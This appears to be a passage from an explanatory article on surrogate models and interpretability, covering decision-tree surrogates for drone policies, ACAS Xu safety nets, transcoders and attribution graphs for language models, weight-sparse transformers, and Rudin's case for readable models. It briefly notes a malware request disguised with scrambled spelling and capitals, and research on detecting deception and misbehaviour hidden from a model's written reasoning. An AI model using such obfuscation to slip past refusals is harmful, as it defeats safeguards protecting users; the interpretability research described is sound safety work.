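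The researchers then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. Analysing all the drones together would have taken too long, so they analysed them in pairs and represented the others with a statistical model based on 1,000 simulated runs. The PRISM model also gives each leaf of a tree a small chance of a random action, to allow for wrong decisions at that leaf.

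PRISM checked 18 properties for five drones in 52 minutes. The model met 16 of them, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. Both failures concerned performance. The drones reached all three targets in 43.8% of runs and divided up their roles in 68.8%, but the requirements were 50% and 75%.

Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs and compared six of the properties:

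| Property | Tree model | Networks | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Leaving the area | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Keeping a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| Reaching at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| Reaching all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

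The networks did slightly better than the tree model on all six, so the model's estimates were conservative here. The paper describes the safety deviations as "all within 95% CIs" (confidence intervals), but every difference in its table is larger than its interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The comparison also leaves out two of the five safety properties, those on deadlock and on staying in contact.

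Farooq and Iqbal's figures contradict another of their claims, that the collision probability for seven drones would still be well below 1% after allowing for error. They allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points for the 21 pairs. Adding this to the calculated probability of 0.41% gives 2.09%. Even with five drones, ten pairs would add 0.8 points to 0.3%, for a total of 1.1%.

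The true error may be much smaller. The figure of 0.08 is how much the overall collision probability changed in a test that halved the data, so multiplying it by the number of pairs probably overstates the error. But a change observed in one test isn't an upper limit.

### From disagreement to a safety bound

Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound that links the tree's failure probability to the network's. To derive it, imagine starting both policies in the same state and exposing them to the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. The network can therefore fail in a run where the tree succeeds only if the two have disagreed at least once. Over *H* steps, the probability of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is *H*ε. This gives

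$$p_N\le p_S+H\varepsilon$$

where *p*<sub>N</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub> are the probabilities that the network and the surrogate fail during a run. (The factor is *H*, not *H*², because a run can only fail once, whereas the costs in Ross and colleagues' analysis can add up at every step.)

For the drones, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, the disagreement would have to satisfy

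$$\varepsilon\le\frac{0.01-0.003}{200}=0.000035$$

This is 0.0035%, or one decision in about 28,600. The trees disagreed with the networks on one decision in 48, which is 600 times too often. Increasing the trees' depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the number of nodes but lowered the disagreement only from 2.1% to 1.7%.

#### Where to measure disagreement

The derivation also requires ε to be an average over all the steps of complete runs that begin as they would in service. Either the network or the tree can control these runs, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The bound doesn't follow if ε is measured on a random sample of possible states, or on the training data from DAgger or VIPER, which mixes runs by many different trees.

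With several drones, a disagreement between any one drone's tree and its network can change what happens to all of them. Farooq and Iqbal measured a disagreement rate of 2.1% for each drone separately, so with five drones, up to 10.5% of steps could involve a disagreement. The bound then rises from 4.2 to 21, and a 1% guarantee would require each tree to disagree with its network on at most 0.0007% of decisions.

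Testing for such low rates takes a lot of data. Farooq and Iqbal measured fidelity on 20,000 decisions. Even if they had found no disagreements, they could only have concluded with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate was below about 0.015%. Lowering that bound to 0.0035% would take about 86,000 independent decisions without a disagreement.

Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close match on safety to the location of the disagreements, only 7% of which were within two cells of another drone. But counting only those 7% would still give a bound of about 30%. We also can't ignore the other 93%, because a different move in open space can lead to a collision several steps later.

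The simulation is much better evidence about the networks. If a rate of 0.2% means 20 collisions in 10,000 independent runs, the true probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This estimate depends on the simulator and on drones starting in random positions, but not on the tree. Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered or hostile starting positions could give different results.

### Deploying the tree

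If the tree replaces the network, the proof applies to the system in use and the fidelity gap no longer matters. Sometimes the replacement is even easy to read. For the pole-balancing task CartPole, one of Vasic and colleagues' surrogates amounts to a single rule: push right if

$$2.18\,x+7.22\,v+20.64\,\theta+25.33\,\omega>-1$$

and push left otherwise. Here *x* and *v* are the position and velocity of the cart, and θ and ω are the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Their best surrogates for this task got the maximum score and agreed with the network more than 99% of the time.

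Trees perform less well on harder tasks. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and it still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189). Liu and colleagues found that VIPER's trees won fewer than 1% of games in a StarCraft II battle with eight soldiers to control.

A proof about a deployed tree also holds only for a particular model of the environment and, often, for a limited number of steps. Using a linear approximation of CartPole's physics, Bastani and colleagues proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for ten steps. Vasic and colleagues' proofs have the same limits.

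König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, showed that extracted trees can fail after step 10. They used VIPER to extract 21 CartPole trees and tried to verify each for 200 steps, but none passed. By simulating from 100 million starting states, they found actual failures for 20 of them. One tree that scored almost perfectly failed from only 12 of those states. A test with 1,000 random runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

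#### Learning from failed proofs

VESPA (Verifiable Symbolic Policy Adaptation) uses failed proofs to improve the tree. For CartPole, its verifier starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. It cuts this box along the tree's thresholds, so the tree chooses the same action throughout each piece. For each piece, it calculates a new box that contains every possible next state, then repeats the process. If no box includes an unsafe state, the tree is safe for the number of steps checked. The boxes are slightly larger than they need to be, so the verifier can raise a false alarm but can't wrongly declare a tree safe.

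When a box includes an unsafe state, VESPA traces back ten steps to find the states that led to it. It then continues training the tree, starting half of the practice runs from those states, and verifies the new tree.

König and colleagues applied this method to trees trained directly on the task, without an original network. For CartPole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without counterexamples reached at least 85.2. They could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, mainly because the verifier ran out of memory. The extra training also lowered the average score from 496 to 423 out of 500.

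The results were better for a version of MountainCar. VESPA produced a tree with a full proof in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples, and the average score rose from 84 to 92.

Repairs like these make sense only if the tree is the system in use. VESPA's training rewards safe behaviour regardless of what an original network would do, so applying it to an extracted tree could make the tree safer but less faithful to the network. The question that Bastani and colleagues added to their Pong tree could have the same effect.

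### Bounding the effect of disagreement

If the network has to stay in control, the engineer needs a proven limit on how much its disagreements with the surrogate matter. Exact conversion, as in Chang and colleagues' method, eliminates disagreement but is practical only for small networks.

Approximating a network more closely with simple thresholds soon takes too many rules. In the two-input braking example, halving the fidelity gap took twice as many speed bands. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves a general version of this result. With *B* thresholds per input, the disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/*B*, but a slanted boundary with *d* inputs can require a number of rules that grows as *B*<sup>d−1</sup>. With five inputs, halving the disagreement could therefore take 16 times as many rules.

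A more promising approach is to weigh each disagreement by its consequences. Garrido-Merchán extracted rule lists from networks that had learned to find a key and open a door in a small grid world. A standard worst-case bound on the reward lost by using the rules is

$$J(N)-J(S)\le\frac{2R\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this formula *J* is the expected total reward, *R* is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ, here 0.99, reduces the value of later rewards. If ε is 1%, the bound is 200*R*. No two policies can differ by more than that anyway, so the bound is uninformative. The exact difference is

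$$J(N)-J(S)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s:\,S(s)\ne N(s)} d_N(s)\,A_S(s,N(s))$$

Here *d*<sub>N</sub>(*s*) is the share of time the network spends in state *s*, with later steps weighted less. *A*<sub>S</sub> is the extra reward from taking the network's action once and then following the rules. A disagreement that doesn't affect the outcome adds nothing to the sum. The bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the worst-case one and was informative in all 15 training runs. An engineer could use the same formula for safety by treating a crash as a negative reward.

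However, Garrido-Merchán calculated these values by going through all 16,944 states the system could reach. In such a small problem, an engineer could run the network in every state and check its safety without a surrogate. Farooq and Iqbal mention existing tools that do this for a single agent. The formula is still useful for showing which disagreements matter.

Another option is to leave a safety margin. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers policies trained on a simplified model and then used on the full system. It bounds the added risk in terms of how closely the full system follows the policy's commands, and suggests compensating with a stricter safety limit in the simplified model. Similarly, an engineer could require a surrogate to be safer than the network needs to be. No margin would be enough for the drones, though,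 because *H*ε alone is 4.2.

### Falling back on a trusted table

For ACAS Xu, engineers can correct the networks using the lookup table they were trained on. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run a network at every grid point of such a table, compare its advisory with the table's, and store the table's advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the system first checks these stored exceptions and runs the network only if the current state isn't among them. The system's output therefore always matches the table at the grid points.

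The researchers built these "safety nets" for two simplified, open-source systems. HCAS advises horizontal turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

| System | Grid points | Network matches table | Size of networks | Size of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

These percentages correspond to about 7,500 exceptions for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, and a more compact format could shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB. A less accurate network makes the system larger but doesn't make it less correct at the grid points. Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach satisfies EASA's objective on how well a network generalises, because they have checked every grid point instead of estimating an error rate from a sample.

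The guarantee doesn't fully cover what happens between grid points. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest point, so it gives the table's advisory for a slightly different encounter. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points instead. An earlier safety net from 2021 avoided this problem by dividing the input space into 304,000 boxes. Solvers checked whether the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box, and the system stored table entries for the boxes where they couldn't prove this. But this version covered only one combination of aircraft speeds and one value for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

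Full-scale systems would also need much more memory. HCAS assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 for each part of HCAS.

A verified tree can't simply replace the table. If the tree overruled the network whenever they disagreed, the combined system would always take the tree's action, making the network redundant. *Shielding* instead uses a separate component that overrides the network only when the network's action would be unsafe. König and colleagues point out that the shield then needs its own safety proof and must stay in place as long as the system operates.

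## Do these methods work on large language models?

The methods for ACAS Xu depend on the network having only a few inputs, each with a name and a unit. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, instead receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It outputs a probability for every possible next token, and writes a reply by repeatedly adding one token to the text and running again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

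A decision tree over these inputs would split on tests such as "is the fifth token a quotation mark?". Adding a word at the start of the prompt shifts every token, which can alter the result of such a test without changing anything relevant. Even a simple rule, such as "close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it", would need a separate branch for each position where the opening mark could be. LIME can still estimate which words mattered for one output, but a readable tree over all prompts isn't realistic. Researchers have therefore built surrogates for the model's internal computation, whose rules can refer to a feature such as "inside a quotation" instead of a token at a fixed position.

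### Anthropic's replacement model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. *Attention* layers copy information from one token's list to another's. *MLP layers* (multi-layer perceptrons) process each token separately, using thousands of units called *neurons*.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP layers of two models with a *cross-layer transcoder*. One was a small 18-layer test model and the other was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the layer. At layer ℓ it computes

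$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here *x*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the token's list of numbers at that layer, *a*<sup>ℓ</sup> holds the transcoder's features, and *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> is its approximation of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Because of the sum, a feature can contribute to its own layer and to all later ones. Training minimises the squared difference between *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> and the real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

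The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

With the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was correct but less than 80% confident, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. Still, a surrogate that differs from the original on half of these harder prompts can't replace it.

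#### Error terms

To explain an output, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for that prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at every layer and token, and add it back as a fixed *error term*. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine where information moves. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is not evidence of fidelity, because the error terms would produce a match however bad the transcoder was.

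With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A source feature *s* with activation *a*<sub>s</sub> contributes

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to a target feature *t*. If a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, for instance, it contributes 2. Drawing all these contributions as arrows gives an *attribution graph*, which runs from the tokens of the prompt to the output. In one of the paper's examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the last three words to features that promote its first letter, and from there to the output.

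Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so nobody can trace them further. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and 39% to error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the prompt. These figures come from a single prompt.

The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. For another acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than errors or removed nodes. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. As with decision trees, a shorter explanation leaves out more of what the model does.

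#### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59" using one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 left the approximate size unchanged but changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself.

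Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. Changes to the replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably over further layers. Long chains of reasoning in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

Some graphs miss the important step. When the model is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph attributes this to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention. The model also refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered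 the refusal. The transcoder was probably trained on little text like this. Safety investigators are especially likely to need explanations for such unusual inputs.

These results date from March 2025. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes an open-source library that researchers outside Anthropic can use to build similar graphs. The library has been tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

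### Training a model with almost no connections

The sparse decision layers described earlier leave the rest of the network dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made every layer sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

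They then looked for the *circuit* behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. A circuit is the smallest set of units that can do the task while every other unit stays fixed at its average value. They set a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right completion. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

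The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. A decision tree would need a branch for every position to express this rule.

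#### A rule that predicted failures

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. It computes the average number of opening brackets per token and compares this with a threshold, when it should count how many lists are still open. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A simple list with one opening bracket in 8 tokens scores 0.125, so the model correctly closes it with one bracket. A list inside another list, with two opening brackets in 8 tokens, scores 0.25 and correctly gets two. But if the inner list is longer, with two opening brackets in 20 tokens, the score is only 0.1 and the model outputs one bracket instead of two.

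The numbers here are invented, but Gao and colleagues used this reasoning to correctly predict that long nested lists would cause errors in the real model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list caused the opposite mistake. An engineer who had tested only short lists would have extracted the rule "two open lists, two closing brackets" and found no exceptions.

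#### Cost and bridges

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way, and they haven't been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A researcher needed about a day to explain each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had chosen because the circuits seemed simple.

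One proposal for a dense model already in use is to train a sparse model alongside it, with a *bridge* between the two at each layer. The bridge's encoder converts the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts them back. Training also runs mixtures of the two models, with some layers from each, and rewards mixtures whose outputs stay close to the dense model's. The sparse model is then a surrogate for the dense model's internal steps as well as its outputs.

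In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type unit to indicate a single mark and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests show that the dense model represents something similar at that point, but neither measures how often the two models agree. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow behaviours such as deception, and these models could contribute to a safety case.

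A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. Explaining weights individually matters because a weight that seems clear in one task's circuit may do something different in another's.

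### Using an open model to explain a closed one

Transcoders and bridges require access to a model's internal values. Most customers of commercial language models see only the output and, for some models, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. An auditor might instead study an open model that gives similar answers, but nobody has fitted that model to the closed model's outputs, so it isn't a true surrogate.

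Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this idea on eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which are closed. In the main test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers recorded each model's log-odds and how much these changed when they removed one sentence:

$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})},\qquad \Delta\ell=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without the sentence})$$

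If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41, so the sentence's *attribution* is 1.79. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the squared correlation (*r*²) between the two sets of log-odds and between the two sets of attributions. The table gives the median of each over all pairs.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Attributions |
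|---|---|---|
| All questions, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All questions, removing single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Questions where the answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Questions where the answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer is yes and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer is no and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Two models can therefore agree on the answers and still rely on different parts of the text. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the low figure for attributions, because repeated measurements correlated at 0.913 or more. However, the contrast between the two columns is partly an effect of pooling, since much of the agreement in log-odds arises because both models tend to answer yes when the correct answer is yes. Among questions that both models get right, their attributions agree more than their log-odds do.

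Similar internal behaviour did not predict similar attributions either. The open models' attention fell on the same parts of the text, with a median *r*² of 0.904, but one model's attention patterns explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (0.002). Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models with matching predictions or mechanisms need not have matching attributions.

They also used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence had most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for choosing at random and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where its guesses were reliable. An auditor would need to measure attributions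 on the closed model itself, which is possible only if its owner provides the probabilities.

### Are individual neurons readable after all?

Researchers built transcoders largely because they thought individual neurons were too polysemantic to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

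Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated triggers have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what those neurons contribute to the output. One neuron responds to two unrelated kinds of text, about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the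 fact.

A decision rule needs both a condition and a consequence, and this result mainly concerns the consequence. Someone who knows that a neuron promotes "John" still can't list all the situations in which it does.

#### What this means for sparse replacements

If neurons are readable, engineers can study the original model directly, without a transcoder that could introduce errors. The model they describe is then the one in use, but shortening the description can still make it inaccurate.

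In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss measures how well the model predicts real text, so a small rise doesn't show how often the output changed.

Many neurons still remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Nobody can read a rule with 286,000 conditions, even if each has a clear name. A particular behaviour may need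 far fewer, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with earlier finding neuron circuits that are both small and faithful.

The names are also approximate. Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but they compared against random text, which is usually easy to rule out. When they switched a neuron off and simulated its strong activations from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage to the model's predictions. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

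Other researchers are more sceptical of Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings.

Neurons already have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selected neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A sparse replacement is therefore no longer the obvious first step, but it may still give a shorter description. In 2025 tests by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoders did better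 than neurons on every measure used.

### Explanations of one output or general rules?

None of these methods has produced a set of rules that describes a large language model on all inputs. An attribution graph explains one token of one reply. It may suggest a more general rule, but someone has to test that rule on other prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read general rules from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Most of the weights were hard to interpret. With millions of features, many pairs of features have a large weight between them but are never active together, so the weight has no effect in practice. Filtering out these pairs requires statistics on which features are active together in sample text, so the result depends on the sample.

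Addition was an exception because the researchers could run all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" promotes features for sums that end in 5, much like an if-then rule. But when the researchers had only samples of ordinary text, they mislabelled some of these features, such as by mistaking the "6 and 9" feature for a general "ends in 5" feature. Few other tasks have a complete list of inputs that would reveal such a mistake.

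Gao and colleagues' circuits are closer to general rules, since each covers a whole task and the bracket circuit correctly predicted behaviour on new inputs. But the evidence for each comes from examples of that task in a small model. The quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, and the other 32 could matter in other kinds of text. Proving that a circuit's rule always holds within a stated domain would require a solver, as in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*.

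Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now focuses on safety uses within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning and finding out why a particular incident happened. Investigators can often do this work without a complete set of rules, as long as they can test their explanation of the incident on the model.

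## Would a model built to be readable do better?

If the model in use is itself readable, there is no fidelity gap to measure. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models wherever mistakes are serious, as in decisions about bail or medical treatment. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead.
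2. Nobody can trust an explanation in a given case if it sometimes disagrees with the network.
3. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

Rudin suggests a possible law that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

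### Must an explanation be wrong?

A short, complete and exact set of rules makes the network unnecessary. For example, the braking rule worked out by hand earlier could run in the vehicle instead. But most exact conversions are far too long to read. Lal and Mithal extracted 12,802 rules from a network with nine hidden units, and replacing the network with those rules wouldn't help anyone understand the system.

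An explanation can also be exact but cover only some inputs. Prophecy's proved rules match an ACAS Xu network on every input they cover, but the drone still needs the network for the rest. Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" therefore applies only to readable explanations of a whole network that is too complicated to read.

Rudin illustrates the second step with an explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are wrong, so Rudin concludes that we can trust neither the explanation nor the network. That conclusion is too strong. An investigator looking into one past decision can run the network and the surrogate on that input and see whether they agree. The danger is greater when someone uses the rules to predict decisions on inputs the network hasn't been run on. A poor surrogate also isn't evidence against the network, because engineers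 can test the network's accuracy without the surrogate.

However, two models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS. The linear model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a model that never considers it. Changing one input at a time could settle the question, but the owner of a secret model may not allow it.

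### Why a simple model is often accurate enough

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list for a given dataset and size penalty, produced this alternative from records in Broward County, Florida:

- IF the person is 18 to 20 and male, THEN predict arrest within two years
- ELSE IF they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, THEN predict arrest
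- ELSE IF they have more than three prior offences, THEN predict arrest
- ELSE predict no arrest

The two models have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. This is a weaker result than it seems, because COMPAS isn't a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. But Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods predict rearrest about as well as readable ones do. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

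The proposed explanation is the *Rashomon effect*, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. In machine learning, it means that many different models fit the same data almost equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as

$$R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

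Here $\mathcal F$ is a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and $\hat L$ is the error on the training data. The model $\hat f$ has the lowest error, and θ is the extra error we accept. If the best tree is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is 1%, the set contains every tree that is wrong on at most 21%.

If many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Suppose that of 100,000 possible models, 1% are nearly as accurate as the best and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample, the probability that none of them is in that 1% is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of all models were that accurate, there would have to be 5,156 simple models for the probability to be equally low.

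Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models in practice aren't a random sample. They also prove a version of their result that instead requires every complex model to have a simple one close to it. Engineers can't directly check whether any simple model does well on new data, because they don't have that data. As a rough guide, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms. If all of them do about equally well, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

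#### The role of noise

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, one patient may survive while another with an identical record dies. No model can predict such outcomes perfectly, and a complex model may fit chance patterns in the training data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class are close to the best.

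The argument is about predicting the true answers, not matching a network's outputs. A network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the labels used to train a surrogate contain no noise. A small tree could therefore predict patients' survival as well as the network does but still disagree with it often. On noisy tabular data, this favours Rudin's approach, since a small accurate model may exist even when no small surrogate is faithful.

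*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. The choice between two readable models could therefore determine whether a defendant gets bail.

### Images, sound, language and ACAS Xu

Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to limit what a complex model can gain. The raw inputs are also hard to use in rules, because a single pixel or the air pressure at one instant of a sound recording means little on its own.

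For images, Rudin (2019) recommends networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a particular species of bird, and add up the similarities. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. People can read the final sum but not how the network computes each similarity. Sparse decision layers have the same limitation, and they also lose little accuracy once the features are retrained.

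*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-billion-parameter language model that passes its predictions through a layer of concepts. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But only some of the concepts have names, so part of each prediction has no explanation in words.

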